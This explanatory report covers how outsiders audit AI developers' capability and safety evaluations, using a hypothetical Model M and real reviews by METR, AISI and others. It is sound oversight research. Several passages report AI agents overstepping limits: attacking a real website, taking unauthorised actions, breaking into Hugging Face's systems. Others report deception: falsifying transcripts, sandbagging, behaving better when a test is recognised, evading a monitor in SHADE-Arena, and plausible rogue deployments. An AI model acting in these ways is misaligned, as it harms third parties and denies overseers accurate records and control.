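An auditor should check the 37% as carefully as the 23%. The evaluator improved its harness before the second run. If it tried out changes on the same 200 tasks, some of the 74 passes may come from instructions that happen to suit those tasks. The International Network calls tuning on the data used for the final result one of the most common and most serious mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping the rest for the reported score.

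For Model M, holding back a quarter of the tasks would leave only 50 for the final score. A result of 37% on 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which is too wide to show whether the model is above or below the 30% threshold. If the evaluator instead tuned its harness on separate practice tasks and kept all 200 for the final run, the margin of error for the same result would fall to just under 7 points. The bottom of the range would then be about 30.3%, slightly above the threshold.

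Fine-tuning, or training the model further on chosen examples, can reveal abilities that prompts miss. Charnock and colleagues consider it especially useful for models that users will be able to modify. An evaluator that skips it may underestimate what the model can do. Fine-tuning on the test tasks, however, will inflate the score.

Contamination, where a model has seen a task's solution in training or finds it online during the test, also raises scores. Private tasks reduce the risk. For public tasks, OpenAI suggests checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it.

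Auditors often have to rely on the evaluator's word that a test environment has no internet connection. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that the evaluator Irregular had run hacking tests that were supposed to be offline, but a configuration mistake had left the environment connected. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, and one of them attacked a real website as though it were part of the exercise. Irregular told OpenAI that the same environment had led to related incidents with other developers' models.

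OpenAI disclosed a separate incident at AISI, which had allowed internet access so that models could download tools as a real attacker would. Some models took unauthorised actions outside the exercise. AISI said that a lack of explicit instructions about internet use may have contributed.

An auditor who read only the test plan for Irregular's exercise, or the instructions to the models, would have concluded that the environment was isolated. A better check is to try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, then examine the network logs from the test period. If a connection existed, the auditor has to find out which attempts used it. Those results may not reflect the model's ability, since it could have passed by looking up a solution or failed by going after the wrong target.

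### A model that underperforms on purpose

A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms in a test. This would make a dangerous model look safe, and re-grading wouldn't expose it, because a deliberate failure would get the same grade as a genuine one. AISI found that some models could sometimes underperform strategically when testers prompted them to, although that doesn't show that they would do so unprompted.

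Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag (deliberately underperform) if it had a reason to. According to OpenAI's account, Apollo set up a context in which the model understood that high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. Judging by its behaviour alone, there was little sign of sandbagging.

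Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces. In 52% of the samples from the sandbagging test and 0% of the counterfactual samples, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

A model that recognises a test of its honesty may answer honestly for that reason, so the result is weaker evidence about how it would behave in a test it didn't recognise. The traces don't show that GPT-5.5 would otherwise have sandbagged, and its correct answers still count as evidence that it wouldn't have. But an auditor who saw only the scores would have had no reason for caution. A model can also suspect a test without writing its suspicion down, so traces that don't mention a test don't prove that the model was unaware of one.

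With deeper access, an evaluator could also fine-tune the model to try hard and see whether its score jumps, or examine its internal signals for signs of deliberate failure. Charnock and colleagues report that researchers have had some success with internal methods on open models, but in January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed model.

This doubt applies less to Model M's second run. Sandbagging could have lowered the score of 74 but not raised it, so the model can do at least that well under those conditions.

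### Runs that nobody reported

An evaluator could have made both runs of Model M and published only the first, and every statement in its report might still be true. The International Network recommends that evaluators record each setting they tried and discarded, and why. An auditor could then see from the record that the evaluator had tried a stronger set-up.

The auditor can also check for missing runs by comparing the transcripts with the developer's usage records. If each attempt is limited to 2 million tokens, 200 attempts can use at most 400 million. If the evaluator's account had used 4 billion, the auditor would want to see the other runs.

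AISI makes selective reporting harder by planning its tests before it receives the model. *Early lessons* describes how staff write and approve the methods, the scoring rules and a draft of the report in advance. They leave the final prompts and settings undecided because these depend on the model. An auditor who has this plan can check whether the evaluator dropped a planned run or added a convenient one.

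### How much access the checks require

Some of these checks need only logs and configuration files, but others require the model itself. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside evaluators:

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer tells the evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including a helpful-only variant; read its reasoning; switch filters on and off | System prompt, available tools, outline of training topics, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
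| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, change how it selects words, see the probabilities behind its output | Also detailed test methods and run settings | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Also examine and alter its internal signals; test the filters directly | Also full internal test reports and transcripts, detailed training data | More than 20 working days |

The levels describe access, unlike the similarly named AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an auditor claims. Charnock and colleagues match the access levels to three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. This match is their interpretation, and the code doesn't define the levels.

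At AL1, an auditor can repeat Model M's 200 tasks with a larger budget and without refusals. Fine-tuning the model to look for hidden ability requires AL2. If the auditor suspects that the developer's staff have already seen a score above 30%, it needs the full internal reports that come with AL3. At AL1, it would have only the developer's assurance that no such result exists. OpenAI once gave METR this kind of assurance, stating that nothing in OpenAI's internal results contradicted METR's findings.

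Outside evaluators have often had less than even the lowest level of access. According to Charnock and colleagues, they had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually not to build a new harness or repeat a run that went wrong.

### Costs and limits of stronger testing

Stronger tests cost more, but a single run can be inexpensive. In the study with Irregular, AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and none reached $60. At that average, one attempt at each of Model M's 200 tasks would cost $2,000, and five attempts $10,000. Costs rise quickly on hard tasks because each further gain of the same size takes twice as many tokens. AISI is looking for ways to predict high-budget scores from cheaper runs, and for the smallest budget at which a model stops solving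 new tasks. Until those methods exist, an evaluator with limited money can run a sample of the tasks at a much larger budget and check whether the score changes.

Security risks are harder to quantify. An evaluator with deep access could leak a developer's secrets, work out details of the model's design, or misuse a version without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that the model can stay on the developer's servers, and that other industries already control similar risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and supervised visits. They think these measures would probably be enough for AL2, but some of the technical tools for deeper access are still too slow or cumbersome. Their paper was published before the incidents at Irregular and AISI, and it covers leaks by people more than models acting outside a test. An auditor who requests a run without safeguards should also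 ask who will monitor the network.

Tailored tests are also harder to compare. If every model has its own harness and budget, a higher score may reflect a better harness. AISI has tracked the length of hacking tasks that models can complete with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens, so that differences between models don't come from differences in budget. But a fixed budget can distort comparisons too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the rise in task length among models from the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. ARC Prize now publishes labelled scores from both of its harnesses, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matching budgets across a wide range. Comparability matters less for a claim about a threshold, which concerns what one model can do.

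No test can prove the most a model can do, because somebody may always find a better harness. AISI said in *Early lessons* that it was far from being able to claim that its methods came close to what a determined actor could achieve. This limits only conclusions about what a model can't do. A single sound run with 74 passes shows that Model M can exceed 30% on these tasks, but no number of runs with fewer than 60 passes would prove that it can't.

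A curve that has levelled off is some evidence of a limit. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that the test itself may cause the plateau, for instance by limiting the number of turns or handling long histories badly. A developer can therefore defend "below the threshold" only with respect to the strongest conditions that somebody has tried, and the auditor should state those conditions in its conclusion. If Model M had passed only 50 tasks in the second run, with no improvement after 10 million tokens, the auditor could have written:

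> Model M solved 50 of 200 tasks (25%) in the strongest harness available to us, with up to 20 million tokens and one attempt per task. Its score did not rise after 10 million tokens. We did not fine-tune the model.

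## Reviewing a developer's evidence without repeating its tests

An outsider could rerun Model M's 200 tasks for a few thousand dollars. Some experiments behind safety claims cost hundreds of times as much, so outsiders may have to judge them without repeating them. In such a methodology review, they usually read the plans, scoring rules and transcripts, and question the staff who ran the tests.

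### Reviewing, testing and probing

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides outside work on the company's models into independent evaluation, methodology review and expert probing. The table shows how they differ.

| | Who designs the test | Who runs it | What the outsider can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | The outsider | The outsider | A result of its own |
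| Methodology review | The developer | The developer | Whether the developer's method and evidence suit its claim |
| Expert probing | Each expert, from problems in their own field | The expert | An informed opinion of how useful the model is |

In one example of probing, OpenAI asked specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a version of GPT-5 without refusal training. The specialists then scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

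In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum says a methodology reviewer should check whether the test measures the ability that leads to harm, which tasks and kinds of user it leaves out, and whether the scoring and statistics are sound. The Forum thinks reviews are most useful early, while the developer can still change the design. It also warns that reviews can't catch mistakes that arise only when somebody runs the test.

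A reviewer who read the plan for Model M's first run could have objected that the developer's threshold doesn't specify a token budget, and that 2 million tokens looks low for a current model. But the reviewer could not have known that the score would rise to 37% with a better set-up, or that the evaluator would leave an answer file in the test environment.

### The gpt-oss experiments

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. OpenAI can't take it back, and an attacker can remove its refusals. Before the release, OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model to "High" capability, the level in its Preparedness Framework at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. In biology, for instance, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological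 threats.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers took the role of an attacker. They trained the model to stop refusing, then to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars, and they used OpenAI's own most effective training methods. Overall, the fine-tuned versions still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged below High.

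OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to assess this method: METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI says it chose a review because few organisations outside the major AI laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments.

METR received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of test attempts. The transcripts and the draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model that the researchers had fine-tuned for harm. The reviewers also met with the researchers for what OpenAI describes as a one-hour question session. After receiving the reviewers' recommendations, OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b. The Forum advises this timing, but it means that METR based its recommendations on another model's results. To judge how OpenAI had responded to them,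 METR relied on the published paper and OpenAI's own account.

OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Recommendations had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. A three-month laboratory study with novices would have been out of scope, however informative.

### What became of METR's recommendations

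METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. Its own tally of what OpenAI implemented looks like this:

| Kind of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model has to explain how to fix laboratory procedures that contain a deliberate error. METR gave this test special attention because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three of OpenAI's four biology tests. If ProtocolQA was faulty, OpenAI would have lost its main evidence for rating a model below High in biology.

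METR asked for checks on the test's reliability. An earlier version overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. METR also asked OpenAI to fine-tune on data more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI used o3 to insert errors into published laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss-120b to find them. The model still fell short of the human experts, which is stronger evidence of limited ability than a low score without that training would have been.

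Three more of the urgent recommendations were that OpenAI spell out the attacker's assumed resources, report refusals separately from inability, and plot scores against the amount of computation used during the test. METR wanted such plots for both biology and hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company added plots for both, but METR found one for only a single test in the published paper. METR still counts the recommendation as implemented, so its tally includes work that it found only partly done.

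In its sixth urgent request, METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High and for its reasons for including ProtocolQA. OpenAI explained that ProtocolQA measures an error-detection skill that its other tests don't, but it published no criteria. It told METR that it makes such decisions holistically, also considering threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them, whereas the Model M claim states its threshold of 30%. METR calls this recommendation partially addressed.

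METR writes that OpenAI's model card indicates OpenAI incorporated 9 of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The one partially addressed recommendation may explain the difference, although METR doesn't say so. OpenAI's card has no separate count for METR. It reports that the three reviewers together made 22 recommendations and that OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent.

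Those totals can't be reconciled with METR's if both organisations counted the same way. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and six of the 12 urgent ones, the other reviewers would have made five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged or split some items before counting. An adoption rate means little unless the reviewer and the developer agree on what they are counting, and it gives a small clarification the same weight as a missing threshold.

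### "Review and validate"

METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of releasing its weights. Its review covered biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but not AI self-improvement, the other category that OpenAI tracks. OpenAI asked METR to consider whether the justifications for the thresholds were clear, but not whether they were valid. The review also excluded actors with more resources than the attacker OpenAI assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights.

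OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, and METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the published paper with an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change. But the comparison concerned OpenAI's response to the recommendation on the High criteria, the only urgent recommendation METR thought was unresolved. Readers therefore can't see how OpenAI's wording on that point changed.

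OpenAI wrote in the model card that it had engaged the experts "to independently review and validate" its methodology. METR made recommendations, reported which ones OpenAI had followed and set out a remaining concern, whereas someone who read only that phrase would expect the experts to have declared the method valid. OpenAI also wrote that it had "clarified the preparedness criteria", but METR found that it had published no clear criteria. In its November account, OpenAI said the reviewers had highlighted gaps relevant to the decision and that these "were addressed".

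The card's appendix is more informative. In it, OpenAI lists the changes it made and explains why it rejected three urgent recommendations, which shows that the reviewers did not simply approve the work. For example, one reviewer wanted to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test because removing it would have left a major gap.

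OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b was below High. Wallace and colleagues say their paper doesn't aim to make a final determination of the risk.

Besides reviewing the method, SecureBio tested a fine-tuned version of the model. It found that the model generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight competitor that had not been fine-tuned for the comparison, but was less reliable than o3. The tests were independent, but they relied on OpenAI's fine-tuning, which the methodology review examined. If OpenAI had fine-tuned the model badly, SecureBio could have run every test correctly and still underestimated what an attacker could achieve.

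### Reviewing a case that a model won't sabotage

In its reviews for Anthropic, METR instead assessed a written argument that draws on many tests. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argue that Anthropic's models pose a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of sabotage. They define sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own, against its developers' intentions, and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They consider nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. METR carried out what the Forum calls a holistic review, in which the reviewer follows the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.

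METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes much deeper access than METR had for gpt-oss. Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR also made a checklist of the assumptions its analysis depended on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. Anthropic responded to each item, but METR can't publish the responses.

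To check Anthropic's responses, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic allowed this, and METR could approach staff privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account didn't differ substantially from the checklist.

Anthropic had to correct at least one of its first answers, which had indicated that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This mattered because a model penalised in training for certain thoughts may stop writing them down without giving up the related behaviour. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR relied on Anthropic's staff to look for that evidence and report it. METR could not directly verify some other answers, including Anthropic's estimates of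 how far it had scaled up training between models.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It still listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version of the review, partly because Anthropic had changed the report. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned goals without writing anything revealing in its reasoning. METR also thought that Anthropic had been too confident in ruling out that the model recognised its alignment tests. Both problems were less worrying because Opus 4 had limited abilities.

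That reassurance weakens as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) deals with the same kind of argument for Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR gave a verdict on each main claim:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Mostly agree |
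| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |
| The model's limits, together with security and monitoring, make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Agree |
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Agree |

METR accepted that the assessment had found no dangerous goals, but was unsure whether the assessment would have found them if they existed. METR had seen low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment missed, and worried that the model behaved better when it recognised a test. METR also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of employees.

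METR could still agree with the overall conclusion because it had other evidence. Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and METR says it would have been less confident without that record. Its agreement is therefore only partly an endorsement of Anthropic's argument. A reviewer working before release would not have had that record.

The same review describes an error that documents alone may not reveal. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting a monitor's attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models. It then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide what it was doing, but slightly more inclined to expect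 undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

Because Anthropic revised its reports, a review also needs to specify which version it covers. For the pilot, METR published its view of the last draft. For Opus 4.6, it published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions and recommended the review of the earlier version, which was the one METR had originally received. METR (2026) did the same in May for another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, the argument that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models pose very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. Publishing both reviews lets readers see how good the developer's argument was before the reviewer helped to improve it.

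### Investigators inside OpenAI

Outsiders can learn more as embedded evaluators, who work on the developer's premises for a period with access to internal records and staff. METR did a brief version of this in July and August 2026, after agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved.

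METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the records. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, and the investigators at first worked with about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could miss agents that contributed in other ways. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simpler search for agents that used a shared message board. The investigators already had some of these. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, and had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

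They also tested whether the new set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it, since many had small parts missing. An auditor can use the same method wherever there is a second record that the developer didn't select.

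The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and the investigators expect that others remain. Sol had also taken part in the incident, so METR couldn't rule out that it had lied about what it read. In addition, agents had deliberately falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts.

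Shortly before the first visit, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The table compares the access that METR thinks a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder, with the access the investigators had at OpenAI.

| Access for a thorough investigation | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the main model |
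| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | None reported; the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

The investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI published a separate report, which the investigators did not see beforehand and did not set out to confirm. Their work supports claims about how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, but not the claim that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

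METR took no payment, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from its report. METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. Embedded evaluators who hope to be invited back will face the same pressure to avoid offending the developer.

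### Cost and control

OpenAI has a good argument for having outsiders review the gpt-oss experiments instead of repeating them. No outside group could easily have matched its computing budget, and none had its internal training system. After the release, anyone with enough money could try to fine-tune the model, but by then OpenAI could not have withdrawn the model in response to a bad result. The review also improved the work, most clearly by strengthening the evidence from ProtocolQA.

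The cost of the experiments doesn't justify every limit that OpenAI imposed on METR. OpenAI could have shown METR its criteria for High capability without running more training. It could also have shared transcripts from gpt-oss-120b with little extra work once the experiments were done.

The opposing argument is that a reviewer sees only what the developer decides to show. Anthropic's mistaken checklist answer and OpenAI's first selection of transcripts support this, though neither company necessarily meant to mislead. In both cases, outsiders asked for more and the developer provided it. That is encouraging, but these are only the cases that came to light. If a developer leaves something out and no reviewer asks about it, the published review will look the same as if nothing were missing.

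Independent testing reduces this dependence on the developer but doesn't remove it, because the developer still supplies the model. It can also produce worse evidence than a review, because an outside team with a week of access and a weak harness may underestimate the model's capabilities more than the developer's own staff would.

A reviewer can often get around the problem by asking for a small part of the testing to be rerun. Suppose 90 of Model M's failed attempts had stopped at the token cap, and the reviewer picked 40 of them at random to rerun in the better set-up. If 12 of the 40 succeeded, the reviewer could expect about 27 successes among the 90. Adding the 46 original passes gives a total of 73, assuming those passes would hold. The 95% range is roughly 63 to 83, which is entirely above the threshold of 60. At the $10 average that AISI paid for long runs, the 40 attempts would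 cost about $400.

The gpt-oss fine-tuning can't be sampled as cheaply, because most of the money goes on training the model before anyone can test it. Once OpenAI had trained it, though, outsiders could test the result at ordinary cost, as SecureBio did. The high cost of training is therefore a good reason to review the fine-tuning instead of repeating it, but not to exclude outsiders from the tests that follow.

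## Levels of assurance and certificates

Two auditors can examine the same claim about Model M, find nothing wrong, and still give different levels of assurance. One may give an opinion that the claim is correct, while the other reports only that a short examination found no reason to think it was wrong. Accountants have standard wording for this difference, and some writers on AI auditing have adapted it.

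### Three kinds of report on one claim

Suppose Model M's developer drops the words "below the threshold" and states only that the model solved 46 of the 200 tasks (23%), with one attempt at each, the basic harness and a limit of 2 million tokens. IAASB's assurance standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), allows an auditor to report on such a statement at either of two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an "acceptably low level", then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to its attention that suggests the statement is materially wrong. The standard sets no percentage for either risk, but it requires a limited examination to be meaningful, which means likely to raise readers' confidence by a "clearly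 more than inconsequential" amount.

IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020) covers agreed-upon procedures. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of checks, and the practitioner carries them out and reports the factual results. Readers draw their own conclusions. IAASB doesn't count this work as an audit or any other kind of assurance.

| Engagement | A sentence about Model M's 23% |
|---|---|
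| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the developer's statement that Model M solved 23% of the tasks under these conditions is fairly stated in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | "On the basis of the work described here, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the 23% figure is materially misstated." |
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We drew 50 of the recorded failures at random, re-graded them under the evaluator's written rules, and found no errors." |

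If the practitioner added that probably no more than nine of the 156 recorded failures were misgraded, the last sentence would no longer be purely a finding, because it would include an inference about attempts that nobody re-graded.

To support the first sentence, an auditor might re-grade every transcript, compare the transcripts with usage records and confirm the model version. An auditor giving limited assurance might read the evaluator's procedures, question its staff and re-grade ten failures. If one of the ten looked wrong, the auditor would have to investigate until it could decide whether the mistake mattered. But six of the 156 recorded failures were graded wrongly, and a random sample of ten would miss all six about two-thirds of the time, in which case the auditor could truthfully write that nothing had come to its attention.

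A limited-assurance conclusion therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know how thoroughly the auditor checked. The IAASB expects a limited-assurance report to summarize the auditor's work in more detail than a reasonable-assurance report, even though the auditor did less. The report must also state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, but a reader who sees only the conclusion misses both the summary and this statement.

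At either level of assurance, the auditor can conclude that the statement is wrong. If the auditor can't get enough evidence, it must qualify its conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw.

The level of assurance also doesn't broaden the claim. Reasonable assurance on the 23% would not cover the 37% that Model M scored in the second run.

Agreed-upon procedures carry a particular risk here because the client helps choose the checks. IAASB requires the client to acknowledge that the procedures suit the purpose of the engagement, and the practitioner must refuse the work if it knows they don't. If the developer wanted the report to show that Model M was below its threshold, a firm that understood token budgets could not accept a list of checks that included only re-grading.

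An accountancy firm would probably need AI specialists to recognise that problem. Under ISAE 3000, the firm must assess the specialists' competence and objectivity, and it remains solely responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has since amended both standards to reflect work by the accountancy profession's ethics board on the use of outside experts.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for audits of leading AI developers, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level in the table also includes the access listed for the levels below it. "Grey-box" access means a partial view of a model's internal workings, and "white-box" access means a full view.

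| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with filters on or off; written statements from the company | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; computing records; interviews across several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
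| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty, and the last two dates depend on large investments starting soon. The lowest estimate may already be too low for some work. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 of AI credits in their six-day investigation at OpenAI, excluding labor.

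The proposal also lists what an audit at each level can detect and what it can miss. The sample conclusions here are shortened.

| Level | Can detect | Can miss | Sample conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practices that differ from the documents | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks |
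| AAL-2 | Sloppy safety work; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3 | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
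| AAL-4 | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Hardware checks and logs confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

At the two lower levels, auditors look for mistakes and negligence, and assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they can expose most deception, but Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on the result when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 draws on arms-control treaty verification and has no equivalent in existing audit standards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

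An AAL-1 auditor of Model M might repeat the evaluator's run with 2 million tokens. It might also raise the token budget and discover that the developer's original claim was false. An AAL-2 auditor would also confirm that the tested model was the one the developer had released. If the developer had secretly trained a stronger Model N for its own staff, an auditor below AAL-3 could not expect to find out.

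The name "limited assurance" for AAL-1 can mislead readers who know the term from accounting. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 engagements would not qualify as audits under some standards in other fields. They include the level because it still provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

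The AAL scale measures scope as well as confidence. IAASB's two levels can apply to the same statement, whereas a higher AAL usually means that the auditor examines more of the company and does so more closely. This makes sense for judging a developer's overall risk, since a company may have both a well-tested product and an untested internal model. But the scale has no obvious level for a months-long examination of one narrow claim. An auditor could be almost certain that Model M scored 23% and know nothing about the rest of the company, so a report that gives an AAL should still state the claim the auditor checked.

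*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* uses another four-point scale, which rates the system rather than the depth of the audit. The lowest rating, 1, means that the assessors did not get enough access, which is quite different from the meaning of AAL-1. A 2 means that they got enough access but the system fell short of baseline industry expectations. If any stage of development is rated 1, the whole system is rated 1, so a developer cannot improve its result by withholding records of its weakest stage.

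*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that none of the existing schemes it surveys, including the AALs, would have auditors check how well the people involved understand the work. At AAL-2, auditors could interview staff and confirm that the right person had approved a release without asking whether that person understood research that AI systems had largely carried out.

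### What auditors have achieved since January 2026

When Brundage and colleagues published their proposal, Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) noted that Level 1 resembled the outside evaluations that AI companies already used. AVERI, the institute behind the proposal, plans to run pilot audits, but its founder Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it isn't trying to become an auditor. METR has done most of the deeper work that outsiders can read about.

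METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and told METR how its staff used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies instead of a single product, which goes beyond the usual scope of AAL-1. It looked at whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

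The companies had no right to approve this public report, although they could redact their own non-public information. Any of them could also have left the project before approving the use of that information, without METR disclosing it. Readers therefore can't tell whether another developer took part and withdrew. METR says its need for good relations with the companies affected the project's design and some judgement calls.

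METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. This is METR's description of its own work, and it may be right, but the study falls short of AAL-2. The assessment window was one month, while AAL-2 takes several. At AAL-2, auditors would also rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves rather than on what the companies told them.

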